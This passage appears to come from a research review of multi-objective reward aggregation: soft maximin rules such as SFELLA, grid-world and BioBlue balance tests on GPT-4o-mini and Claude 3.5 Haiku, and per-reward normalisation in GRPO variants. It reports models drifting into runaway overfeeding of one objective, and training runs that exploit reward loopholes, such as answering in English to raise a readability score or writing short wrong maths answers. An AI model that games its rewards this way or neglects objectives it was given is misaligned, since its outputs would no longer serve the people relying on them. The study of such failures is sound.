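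Their methods had the highest Gini scores in tests on wildlife management, gathering resources and advertising seven products. The rewards also generally became more even, which is stronger evidence because an agent should do well on the score it trained on. But evenness alone would have been misleading in the resource task, where two older methods also had fairly even rewards because they collected little of anything. The new method that chose actions at random had less even rewards than the other new methods but collected more.

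*FairDICE* trains an agent from a fixed set of recorded experience, so the agent doesn't have to try out unfair policies in the real world. It can maximise Nash welfare or an approximation to maximin without searching for suitable weights. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to make a policy fairer when it is used. It maximises the welfare of the average returns and criticises earlier work for maximising the average welfare of episodes. By its standard, the coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) is perfectly fair, even though every episode leaves one objective with nothing.

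### The soft maximin family

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas designed a family of rules that lie between maximin and the plain sum and need no threshold. Each rule passes every objective's value *x* through a curve and then adds the results. The number *c* sets the scale. Smith and colleagues proposed four curves in their workshop paper:

- Split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA) uses ln(*cx* + 1) for gains and 1 − e^(−*cx*) otherwise.
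- Exponential loss aversion (ELA) uses 1 − e^(−*cx*) throughout, so no gain, however large, is ever worth more than 1.
- Linear-exponential loss aversion (LELA) uses 1 − e^(−*cx*) + *cx*, so large gains keep almost their full value.
- Squared error based alignment (SEBA) uses *cx* for performance objectives and −(*cx*)² for alignment objectives, which must never be positive.

With *c* = 1, SFELLA and the plain sum rank two options worth (3, −1) and (0.5, 0.5) differently. The plain sum is 2 for the first option and 1 for the second. Under SFELLA, the gain of 3 becomes ln 4 = 1.39 and the loss of 1 becomes 1 − e = −1.72, for a total of about −0.33. Each gain of 0.5 becomes ln 1.5 = 0.41, for a total of about 0.81. SFELLA therefore ranks the even option higher and the uneven one below doing nothing.

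The curve penalizes losses far more steeply as they grow. An agent with two objectives would accept a loss of 1 on one of them for a gain of about 4.6 on the other. It would need a gain of about 594 to accept a loss of 2, and about 194 million to accept a loss of 3. SFELLA therefore almost rules out large losses while still allowing trade-offs that involve small ones.

SFELLA penalizes neglect much less when it appears as a missing reward than when it appears as a loss. It gives the balanced policy 5.8, the gold-leaning policy 6.2 and the gold-first policy 4.8. If the gold-first policy collected 57 coins, it would beat the balanced policy, because a drink score of zero subtracts nothing from the total. If the designer had instead recorded the lack of water as a penalty of −6, that penalty alone would lower the total by 402 points, and no realistic amount of gold could offset it.

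### Transforming rewards or learned values

A designer can apply these curves either when rewards arrive or when the agent chooses an action. In the first approach, the agent learns from the transformed rewards. In the second, the agent learns an ordinary action value for each objective and transforms these values when it chooses what to do. An action value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward after taking an action. Smith and colleagues took the second approach.

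Transforming each reward before adding them up gives a different result from transforming the total, because the transformation is nonlinear. Suppose an action leads to a loss of 1 on the same objective at each of three steps. Transforming the rewards gives 3 × −1.72 = −5.2, while transforming the total gives 1 − e³ = −19.1, so the second approach penalises a harm that builds up slowly much more heavily. If a loss of 1 comes before a gain of 1, transforming the rewards gives −1.0, while transforming the total gives 0. The second approach therefore doesn't penalise temporary setbacks, such as a walk across dry ground to reach water.

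But transforming learned values can also conceal rare disasters. If an action has a 10% chance of a loss of 10, its learned value is −1, which SFELLA turns into −1.7. Transforming each possible outcome before averaging would give about −2,200. Smith and colleagues describe their approach as risk-averse, but in this setting it is averse only to a bad average on an objective, not to an occasional very bad result.

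### Bottles, a box and some doors

Smith and colleagues tested their rules against the thresholded lexicographic rule of Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, in four small worlds from the same earlier work. In BreakableBottles, the agent delivers two bottles along a corridor. It can carry both at once, but then each tile between the ends carries a 10% chance that it drops one and the bottle breaks. UnbreakableBottles is the same except that the agent can pick up what it drops. In Sokoban, the agent must push a box out of its way, and the quickest route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner. In Doors, the agent can reach its goal in six moves if it leaves the doors open, or in eight if it closes them behind it.

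The agent received a performance reward for finishing quickly and an alignment reward that penalised disturbance. Rescaling either reward up or down by 10 or 100 gave nine versions of each test, including the original. Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes. The researchers scored it on a measure called R*, which the agent never saw, and reported the average over the learning period. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, repeated the experiments for a journal article, with 100 runs of each, and added the plain sum to the comparison:

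| Test | SFELLA, workshop | Threshold, workshop | SFELLA, journal | Threshold, journal | Plain sum, journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 5.57 | 2.55 | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| BreakableBottles, alignment × 100 | −4.33 | −0.21 | −3.49 | −0.48 | 6.05 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.44 | 26.40 | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Doors | 4.31 | 4.51 | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Sokoban | 11.06 | 10.91 | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

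In the larger experiment, SFELLA kept its lead in BreakableBottles, but its result in Sokoban was much worse than before. After training, it averaged 4.36 in Sokoban, against 40 for the thresholded rule. A run that saves the box scores 40 and one that jams it scores −4, so this average would result if 19 runs in 100 had saved the box. In the other three worlds, the two rules ended up with about equally good policies, but SFELLA made fewer mistakes during training.

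The thresholded agent was slower in BreakableBottles because it sometimes stalled while it was still exploring at random, when every action that would finish the job seemed to carry an unacceptable risk of dropping a bottle. In some runs it caught up only around episode 4,000. Smith and colleagues tested whether smooth feedback explained the difference by rounding the alignment values before applying SFELLA's curve. As this explanation predicts, SFELLA's score fell from 6.61 with steps of 0.01 to 4.08 with steps of 1 and 1.39 with steps of 100. In UnbreakableBottles, however, coarser alignment values helped slightly.

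R* is a somewhat questionable measure for comparing these rules because it is itself a weighted sum. It is the performance reward minus a fixed penalty for the damage left at the end, such as 50 points for each bottle on the ground. The workshop paper describes it as an arbitrary weighted combination in which a unit of alignment is worth 10 to 50 units of performance. No agent could score higher on R* than one that maximised that same sum, which helps explain why the plain sum did so well once the researchers multiplied the alignment reward by 100. Its low scores with the original rewards show only that those weights were wrong. The experiments support SFELLA as a rule for designers who don't know the right weights, though it can fail for them too, as it did in Sokoban.

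SEBA failed because it squares alignment values and negates the result. The worlds gave alignment rewards for changes, so picking up a dropped bottle earned +1. An agent expecting to repair some damage therefore got the same low score as one expecting to cause it.

A further experiment in the journal article used food, drink and gold again to compare SFELLA with MORE, an earlier rule by Rolf that ranks options exactly as ELA does. In a simpler world with only food and drink, an agent using the plain sum had settled on one of them and stayed there. Both curved rules kept food and drink in reasonable balance, but they differed when the researchers made gold more valuable. At 16 times gold's original value, SFELLA's agents spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps on gold, while MORE's spent 40, fewer than when gold was worth less. MORE's agents also spent more time walking between resources.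 A rule can therefore be so protective that the agent passes up a large gain that would do very little harm to the other objectives.

### Units and the zero point

Under a weighted sum, only the ratio between the rewards' scales matters. Two tests in BreakableBottles changed this ratio by the same amount, one by multiplying the alignment reward by 100 and the other by dividing the performance reward by 100. The plain sum scored 6.05 in the first test and 6.01 in the second, while SFELLA scored −3.49 and 5.51. Multiplying by 100 pushed the penalties far down the exponential part of SFELLA's curve, where almost any risk of a dropped bottle outweighs the whole task. The SFELLA agent still found the best policy by the end of training, so the wrong scale only slowed its learning.

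Smith and colleagues designed SFELLA for values mostly between −3 and 3, but the rewards in these worlds reach 25 or 50. They suggest dividing each reward by its average distance from zero, so that a typical value is 1 or −1, but they did not test this. They also expected SFELLA to outperform the thresholded rule most when the scales changed, but found only mixed support. A threshold limits the damage from a very large reward because any amount beyond the threshold does not count.

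The position of zero matters as much as the size of the units. Suppose a designer adds 5 to every value in the earlier example, so that (3, −1) becomes (8, 4) and (0.5, 0.5) becomes (5.5, 5.5). The plain sum is still higher for the uneven option. SFELLA now scores that option higher too, by 3.81 to 3.74, because no value counts as a loss any more. Similarly, a robot that makes ten deliveries a day will try more urgently to improve under SFELLA if it scores −2 for missing a target of 12 than if it scores 10.

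*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) avoids arbitrary units by expressing values as probabilities. Its agent tries to increase how many goals each person could reach, counting each goal as the probability of reaching it. Since no probability exceeds 1, nobody's goal can dominate because of its scale. If *X* is roughly the number of goals a person can reach, one version of the rule ranks situations by the sum of −1/*X* over all people. Two people with 4 reachable goals each give −0.5, while one with 15 and one with 1 give −1.07, so the agent prefers the even split although it has fewer goals in total. Probabilities would also work for an objective with a clear test of success, such as keeping water within a safe range. They suit gold less well, because the designer would first have to decide how much gold counts as success.

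### When every action does some harm

An agent that avoids harming any objective may end up doing nothing. Suppose it has 50 objectives, and each action has an independent 5% chance of harming each one. About 92% of actions will harm at least one objective. If the agent has ten actions to choose from, there is a 45% chance that all ten are harmful. In that case, an agent using maximin does nothing, because every action has a negative score and doing nothing scores zero. Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis. They suspect it also hindered the thresholded agent in the corridor, which could neither put down one of its two bottles nor risk walking on with both.

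Soft rules make paralysis less likely. SFELLA turns a loss of 0.1 into −0.11 and a gain of 0.2 into 0.18, so the agent would accept a slight harm for a slightly larger benefit. But paralysis can return as the possible losses grow, because the gains needed to offset them soon become impossible. Standing still may also be unsafe. For example, every manoeuvre a car makes on a motorway carries some risk, but stopping there is one of the riskiest options.

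Smith and colleagues propose that the agent ask a human when the non-linear rule vetoes an action that the plain sum would have chosen and the agent has no other usable plan. If both rules select the same option, even doing nothing, the agent does not need to ask. This would limit the number of questions, and the answers could help correct the agent's goals.

They have not tested the proposal, and whether the agent asks depends on the units of each reward, which also cause trouble elsewhere. Suppose an action gains 25 on performance and loses 1 on alignment. The plain sum gives 24 and SFELLA gives about 1.5, so both approve and the agent goes ahead without asking. If that one point of alignment stands for an injured bystander, the agent has failed to ask about a serious harm. Multiplying the alignment reward by 10 would turn the loss into about −22,000 under SFELLA, while the plain sum would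 still favour the action by 15. The agent would then stop and ask if it had no other plan.

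## What agents did in tests of balance

A good rule for combining rewards helps little if the agent never learns the behaviour that the rule favours. Pihlakas and collaborators tested whether agents can keep several needs in balance, first in grid worlds and then in short text tasks for language models. Many of the agents failed badly, but the tests do not show that adding rewards together caused the failures.

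### Trained agents in worlds of food and drink

Pihlakas built the grid worlds in order of difficulty. In the simplest, the agent's only reward is for eating, and it can never eat too much. Two more worlds add dangers, either tiles that injure the agent or predators that wander at random. Later worlds give food a target range, then add drink, gold and silver one at a time. The world with food and drink has six reward dimensions, which are all those in the gold-collecting world described earlier except the one for gold.

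According to the software's documentation, biological-alignment-benchmarks' *Biologically and economically aligned multi-objective multi-agent gridworld-based AI safety benchmarks*, an agent eats or drinks automatically while it stands on the right tile, until the supply runs out. When food has no upper limit, the agent can succeed by walking to a food tile and staying there. When food has a target range, it has to leave in time and come back later. When it has two needs, it has to keep travelling between food and water.

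Pihlakas trained agents with three standard algorithms: DQN, which learns to estimate the value of each action, and PPO and A2C, which adjust the policy directly. Each algorithm ran with three neural network designs, making nine kinds of agent. In every world, Pihlakas trained each kind from scratch 100 times, for about a million steps, and then tested it for 100 episodes of 400 steps. An agent that moved at random and another that followed hand-written rules provided rough benchmarks for bad and good scores.

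The tests also included the language model GPT-4o-mini, which read a text description of its surroundings, its bodily readings and its rewards, and replied with a one-word action. To save money, Pihlakas gave it only one training episode and one test episode in each world, and hid the rewards during the test. Nobody adjusted the model's weights, so it could learn only from the record of its earlier moves.

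These are the average scores when the layout of the board changed from episode to episode:

| World | Random moves | Nine trained agents | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.85 | 0.50 to 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with a target range | −90.75 | −92.35 to −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink | −181.76 | −184.61 to −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food, drink and gold | −177.25 | −183.50 to −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
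| Food, drink, gold and silver | −176.47 | −183.42 to −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |

With unlimited food, the DQN agents did almost as well as the hand-written rules. They scored at least 19.4 among the injuring tiles and at least 19 among the predators. This was nearly as much as they scored in safety, so they can't have suffered many injuries. An agent can therefore serve two objectives when those objectives seldom conflict. The PPO agents did much worse among the predators, scoring −22 or below, and GPT-4o-mini scored −67.25.

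All the trained agents did poorly when they had to keep quantities within target ranges. In the food and drink world, every trained agent scored slightly worse than random moves and about 200 points below the hand-written rules. Keeping the board the same in training and testing helped only a little, with the best trained agent averaging −169.57. The hand-written rules' success shows that an agent could have met both needs much better, which is part of what neglect means.

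In some worlds, the rules are not a reliable upper limit. In one where food regrows more slowly when little is left, the rules scored 0.64 and random moves scored 9.04, because the random agent took longer to find the food, which gave the food time to spread. In another, two agents share a single food tile, and each earns a reward when the other eats. GPT-4o-mini scored 11.35 there, while no trained agent scored above −81 on changing layouts.

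### Which need the agents neglected

A single average per world does not show whether an agent went hungry, went thirsty or overate, but a pattern in the scores gives a clue. GPT-4o-mini scored −92.75 with only food to manage and exactly twice that, −185.50, with food and drink. When the layout was fixed, two of the A2C designs averaged the same two scores over 10,000 test episodes, and no agent scored lower in either world.

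The simplest explanation is that these agents never ate or drank, which would make the penalties for going without identical in every episode. If so, they neglected both needs instead of sacrificing one for the other. They may have learned to avoid food for the same reason that a learning driver may settle on staying parked. An untrained agent that lingers on a food tile overeats, and the penalty could teach it to avoid food before it discovers the benefit of eating in moderation.

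Adding gold makes the scores harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini scored 16.45 points more with gold on the board than with food and drink alone. It could have earned those points by collecting gold and ignoring its need for food and drink, or by drinking a little and collecting no gold.

In their standard form, DQN, PPO and A2C learn from a single reward at each step, and Pihlakas defines the reward function that way. But the paper does not state how the separate scores were combined into one reward, so the trained agents may have been maximising a plain sum, a weighted sum or something else.

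A plain sum would not explain these failures. The penalties for shortage and excess already make a balanced policy the best one, as the positive scores of the hand-written rules show. If the agents trained on the totals in the table, they failed to maximise them, whereas the agents in the earlier examples abandoned an objective because doing so raised the sum. The agents in these tests also failed when food was their only need, so neglect of a second need cannot explain all their failures.

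To test the combining rule itself, researchers would have to change only that rule and keep the environment and the learner the same. Smith and colleagues came closer to this when they compared the plain sum with nonlinear rules in their own food-and-drink environment.

Averages can also hide rare but severe failures. Pihlakas reports that some DQN agents did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. The project is publishing step-by-step logs of every reward dimension for the million-step experiments, so other researchers will be able to check which needs the agents neglected and how often.

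### Language models with two needs to manage

A language model in a grid world may fail because it can't find its way to the water. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed that difficulty by turning similar problems into text tasks with no map. At each step, the model reads a few numbers and replies with one or two whole numbers. The tasks are also cheaper to run, and 100 steps fit easily into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

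The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. Each model made ten attempts at each of four tasks, with 100 steps per attempt. It could see its earlier moves and their results throughout. After every move, it received a separate reward for each objective, but no combined total, and an instruction to aim for the best rewards.

One task was to harvest potatoes from a plot where more potatoes grow back when more are left. GPT-4o-mini let the crop reach its maximum but then harvested too little. In one attempt, it was still taking two, three and four potatoes in rotation at the end, although the plot was full at every step. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too many, which slowed regrowth, but never wiped out the crop.

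In another task, the model had to keep a single bodily reading near its target while random changes pushed it up and down. Both models generally managed this by eating when the reading was low and waiting for it to fall when it was too high.

The third task doubled the previous one by giving each model two such readings, each with a target of 100. Food for both was unlimited and feeding one had no effect on the other, so the models never had to choose between them. Yet both models sometimes pushed one reading far beyond its target or stopped correcting a reading that had drifted.

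GPT-4o-mini produced the most extreme example. By the tenth step it was adding ten units to a second reading that was already too high. From step 31 it raised the amount by five at each step, apart from a few short breaks, until it added 325 at step 99. That left the second reading 10,984 above its target. During the breaks it added to the first reading, which stayed within about ten units of its target in all the steps that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print. The model could evidently still manage one need correctly while overfeeding the other.

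At step 99, the model earned a reward of 325 for consuming and a penalty of about 110,000 for the excess. Some failures are still visible in a summed score. Anyone who added these two numbers would have noticed the problem at once, because the penalty was so much larger than the reward.

By that stage, the model could no longer repair the damage and could at best stop adding to the excess. It could lower a reading only by waiting for random changes to reduce it, and in the printed steps these never removed more than seven units at a time. Even at that rate, clearing the excess would have taken more than 1,500 steps.

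Other failures were milder. In one attempt, GPT-4o-mini managed both readings for about 40 steps and then let the second rise more than 220 above its target. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered only with 0 or 7, though other numbers were allowed, and the second reading was 8 to 15 above its target for several steps.

### Equal harvests with unequal rewards

In the fourth task, the two objectives did compete. At each step, the model could harvest up to ten units, divided between objectives A and B, which started with 110 and 120 units. Each additional unit of an objective earned less reward than the one before. Over a whole run, the reward for an objective was roughly 100 times the natural logarithm of the factor by which its total had grown.

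Here are the final totals of three attempts, with an even result for comparison:

| Attempt | A | B | Total units | Logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, no hint | 1,076 | 154 | 1,230 | about 254 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a hint | 125 | 1,105 | 1,230 | about 236 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a hint | 659 | 571 | 1,230 | about 336 |
| Even result | 615 | 615 | 1,230 | about 337 |

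The total is always 1,230 because the models started with 230 units and harvested ten at every step, so a developer who tracked only the total harvest would see no difference between the best attempt and the worst. The logarithmic reward differs clearly between them. In the first attempt, A earned about 229 and B about 25, together a quarter less than an even split would have earned.

Because the utility function was concave, one more unit of B would have earned about seven times as much as one more unit of A by the end of the first attempt. The model had access to both totals, but it received no reminder of what B was worth, because it earned a reward only for what it harvested.

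The failures in the table also differ greatly in seriousness. Pihlakas and Kuriakose include the third attempt among their examples because the model needlessly favoured A, but it lost less than one point of reward by doing so, whereas GPT-4o-mini lost about 100.

The hint was a sentence in the instructions explaining that it is better to balance the totals. Without it, the instructions said only that rewards diminish as the totals grow. According to the rough ratings on the project's software page, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly succeeded with the hint and failed without it. Part of its difficulty may therefore have been working out that diminishing rewards make balance better. But a hint was not always enough. In the attempt shown in the table, GPT-4o-mini began by splitting its harvest five and five, then moved one unit from A to B at each step until it was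 harvesting only B, which it was still doing at step 100.

### How common the failures were

Pihlakas and Kuriakose print only attempts chosen to illustrate different kinds of failure, and they report no overall scores. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an account of the work written with Datta Gupta, they say that some attempts went well to the end. The printed attempts therefore show that these failures happened, but not how often.

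The researchers had good reason not to publish simple averages. The first two attempts in the table average 600.5 units of A and 629.5 of B, which looks almost perfectly balanced, although both attempts ended in collapse. Pihlakas and colleagues point out that a model may favour A in one attempt and B in the next, and that successful attempts make the failures look smaller in an average. Failures also begin at different steps, which an average doesn't show.

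Counting the failed attempts would avoid all of these problems. Pihlakas (2025) proposes doing this in a research plan, *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, with an automatic detector that would flag an attempt once the model had pursued a single objective, against the instructions, for more than a set number of steps in a row. Researchers could then report how many attempts collapsed and when. With only ten attempts per model, such counts would still be rough. If three collapsed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to over 60%.

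Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that short tests may miss these failures because the models understood the task and then drifted away from it. This fits the attempt in which GPT-4o-mini did well for about 40 steps, but is harder to square with the two collapsed harvests, where the models began to favour one objective within the first five steps.

### Why the models may have drifted

The models received each reward separately, never as a sum, and their weights did not change during the task. A summed reward in the task therefore cannot have caused the neglect. If scalarisation contributed, it must have done so during the models' original training, which these experiments did not examine. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four possible explanations for the neglect.

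One possible explanation is that the models imitated themselves. A language model generates text by continuing what came before, and after dozens of steps that is mostly a list of its own answers. It may then extend the pattern in the list instead of following the instructions. The printed answers fit this idea well. GPT-4o-mini gave A five, four, three, two, one and then zero units of the harvest, and it overfed the second reading with 15, 20, 25 and 30 units. Both sequences are easy to continue. The rotation of two, three and four potatoes is a similar but less harmful pattern.

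Imitation does not explain why the model with a single reading usually kept to its target, even though it also had a long list of its own answers in view. A later abstract of *BioBlue* gives imitation as the main hypothesis but says it is unknown why imitation leads to runaway behaviour only when there are several objectives.

Another possible explanation is that language models default to maximising when they are uncertain. Reinforcement learning normally treats more reward as better, and an agent has to learn separately that there can be too much of something. This would explain the ever-larger meals. But a model that simply maximised consumption would have overfed both readings, since food was unlimited, whereas GPT-4o-mini overfed one and kept the other in balance.

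Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suspect that developers trained these models on a weighted sum of rewards, which could have taught the models that neglecting one objective is acceptable. As indirect evidence, they cite an earlier paper in which Anthropic researchers combined helpfulness and harmlessness linearly, but they don't know how the two models they tested were trained.

A habit of adding, if the models have one, would not fully explain their behavior. In the harvest task, every way of dividing ten units gives the same sum, so adding raw amounts would not favor ten and zero over five and five. It also would not lead a model to correct an imbalance once one appeared. Imitation may have started the drift and adding may have let it continue, but no experiment has tested this combination.

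The last explanation is that a long, repetitive conversation gradually changes a model's internal state and makes its behaviour more erratic. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to boredom or fatigue in people, but warn against taking the comparison literally. They cite an experiment in which prompts designed to induce stress changed how well language models performed. But those prompts differ from a long list of numbers, and the length of a conversation cannot explain a collapse that begins in the first few steps.

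A full context window is a less likely cause, since the window was far from full when the failures began. Pihlakas and colleagues note a similar result from Backlund and Petersson, who had language models run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that went off course and rarely recovered, and these failures had no clear link to when the window filled.

Of the four explanations, imitation fits the printed answers best, but the researchers have not tested them against one another. One of the experiments Pihlakas has planned would show the model only the current numbers and none of its earlier answers. The model needs only the current numbers to choose the best move in these tasks, so if the failures stopped, the history would be the cause. If they continued, imitation could not fully explain them.

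Removing the history would remove both imitation and the gradual effect of a long conversation, so it could not show which was responsible. To tell them apart, researchers could paste a short runaway sequence into a new conversation. A model that continued the sequence would be imitating it, since the conversation would be too short for the gradual effect. Pihlakas plans to insert such sequences to see whether possible remedies still work. These include repeating the instructions regularly and returning the model to an earlier point in the conversation when it starts to run away.

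To test the suspicion about training rewards, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on a weighted sum and on a concave combination of rewards, then give both the same tasks. Pihlakas and Kuriakose predict that concave training would favour balance. This experiment would cost far more than changing a prompt, but none of the other tests would examine scalarisation directly.

Both language models date from 2024, and the researchers did most of the work at a hackathon in January and February 2025. They have since revised the paper but have reported no results for newer models, and no independent group appears to have repeated the tests. The results are poor evidence of how current models behave. Pihlakas and Kuriakose are particularly unsure about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such models might notice that a reading is far above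 its target and stop raising it. But they also undergo more reinforcement learning, and they may go over the same task repeatedly as they reason, which could give them more of their own text to imitate.

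## Several rewards in the training of language models

Training uses rewards to change the language model itself, whereas the models in those text tasks read their rewards without being changed by them. A developer who trains a language model on several objectives has to combine them into one learning signal at some stage, and the stage and method affect which objectives the model neglects.

### Where the rewards come from and where they meet

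During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and graders score them. Some graders are short programs that check whether a mathematical answer is right, code passes its tests, or the output has the required format or length. Helpfulness and harmlessness are harder to check, so developers often train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They can also have another language model grade each answer against a rubric. Montero and colleagues did this for medical questions, with 5 to 17 yes-or-no criteria per question.

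Developers can combine objectives before grading by pooling different people's judgements and fitting one reward model to them. They can also add up each answer's scores, or convert each score into its own learning signal and add the signals. Some use a gate, so that an answer earns the reward for being short only if it is also correct. Even a developer with a single reward model usually subtracts a weighted penalty when the language model drifts too far from its starting point.

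*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes the combinations of rewards used to train several models from 2025. Training for Kimi k1.5 added a length reward, with an explicit weight, to rewards from automatic checks and learned reward models. Training for QwQ combined checks of mathematics and code with reward models over several stages. To tell which objective a model will neglect, a reader also needs to know the weights, the range of each score, any gates, and whether the developer scaled the scores before or after adding them. Research papers usually give these details, though mostly for small models.

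### How GRPO turns rewards into a learning signal

Many of these papers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which judges each answer against other answers to the same prompt. With several rewards, the usual procedure is as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, often between 4 and 16.
2. The graders score every answer, and the algorithm adds up each answer's rewards.
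3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average sum from each answer's sum and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the sums vary. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage has a stronger effect.

The third step discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers scored on two yes-or-no rewards. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, the sums are 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second answer earns both rewards instead, the sums are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71, so the model gets no stronger push towards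 an answer that meets both objectives than towards one that meets only one.

Leaving out the division would make the signals different, at ±0.5 and ±1. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on a model learning to call software tools, 0% of its outputs were in the required format after training, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO.

Adding before normalising also lets the reward that varies most dominate. Suppose a model translates a sentence four times. One grader scores readability from 0 to 10, and another gives 1 point for an accurate translation:

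| Answer | Readability | Accuracy | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | +1.05 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −1.05 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 | +0.63 | +1.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | −0.63 | −1.25 |

GRPO pushes the model most strongly towards the first answer, which is readable but wrong. The last column shows the result of normalising each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. This favours the third answer, which does well on both.

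Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a general version of this. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is

(standard deviation of that reward) / (standard deviation of the sum).

If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 5 and 1, their sum has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The first reward has a correlation of 0.98 with the advantage, and the second has a correlation of 0.20. Normalising each reward separately before adding them gives both a correlation of 0.71.

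Giving a reward a small weight may not limit its influence, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the weight. Suppose every answer to a hard problem is wrong, so only the length reward varies within the group. The differences between the answers' scores and the standard deviation of those scores are both proportional to the weight, so it disappears when the algorithm divides one by the other. A length reward with a weight of 0.01 therefore affects training in that group as much as one with a weight of 1. This helps explain why the mathematics model learned to write short, tidy, wrong answers.

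In an experiment reported in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents earned a small extra reward at each step for predicting what they would observe next. Changing the weight of this reward over a tenfold range had no consistent effect on the strength of its signal, and the agents' performance collapsed to 0% or 1% at every weight tested.

### Normalising each reward separately

MO-GRPO and GDPO both normalise each reward within the group and then add the results. In the example with two answers, an answer that earns one reward now has an advantage of 0.71, and an answer that earns both has 1.41. GDPO also rescales the advantages across the batch of prompts so that updates do not grow as the developer adds rewards.

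Normalising each reward separately can still lose differences between answers. Liu and colleagues consider three answers that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on another. Each answer's total is 1, so GRPO produces no learning signal. They say that separate normalisation preserves the difference. It does give each reward a non-zero signal, but the two signals are exact opposites, so they cancel when the algorithm adds them with equal weights.

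Ichihara and colleagues tested their method, MO-GRPO, on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When they trained a small Llama model to translate into Japanese, GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The readability measure penalised difficult Japanese words, and the model learned to avoid them by answering in English. For translation into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese after GRPO, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

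The readability measures also contributed to the problem, because they gave high scores to text in the wrong language. When the researchers added a large penalty for output that was not Chinese, the share of such output fell to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO. Repairing the reward therefore produced most of the improvement in this case. Separate normalisation is more useful when the designer has not yet found the loophole.

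In a third task, the model had to score well with a reward model that favoured long answers while staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised the reward model's score and lowered the length score. MO-GRPO barely changed either, which Ichihara and colleagues regard as the right result for two conflicting objectives. This prevented neglect, but the model also learned very little. They acknowledge that they used automatic judges instead of people, that they had not tried three or more objectives in realistic tasks, and that equal weights are unsuitable when one objective matters more than another, such as safety over style.

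Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on larger sets of problems. In tool calling, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and 80.7% of its outputs had the right format, against 76.3%. In mathematics, the model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). These are the results for two models on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems:

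| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Both methods made the answers much shorter, but GRPO lost more accuracy than GDPO. On easier problems the differences were smaller, and GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate. *Two is better than one*, a 2026 study, also supports normalising each reward separately. It changed only whether the rewards were normalised before or after being added, and found that accuracy stayed at its peak when they were normalised first but gradually declined when they were added first.

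### The easier reward still wins

Even with separate normalisation, the models still optimised the easier objective first. In the mathematics runs, the smaller model earned nearly the full reward for length within about 100 steps under either method, while its accuracy fell. Its accuracy then recovered better under GDPO than under GRPO.

Liu and colleagues tried the obvious response, reducing the weight on length, while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 and then 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers that were too long by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always upwards. The weight had a clear effect only at 0.25.

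It worked better to add a gate, so that the 7B model earned the length reward only for correct answers. Its AIME accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its accuracy before training, but the share of its answers that were too long also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Adding the gate produced a larger gain than replacing GRPO with GDPO. The gate also made the effects of changing the weight more predictable.

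Normalising each reward separately can even make neglect worse, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies a rare success. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem. Eight are correct but too long, seven are wrong and too long, and one is wrong but short enough. An answer earns one point for being correct and one for being short enough. If the algorithm adds the rewards before normalising, the short wrong answer gets the same advantage as the correct ones, 0.85. If it normalises each reward before adding, the short answer gets +3.75 for length, as the only short one, and −0.97 for being wrong. Its total of 2.78 is nearly four times the 0.72 that each correct answer gets.

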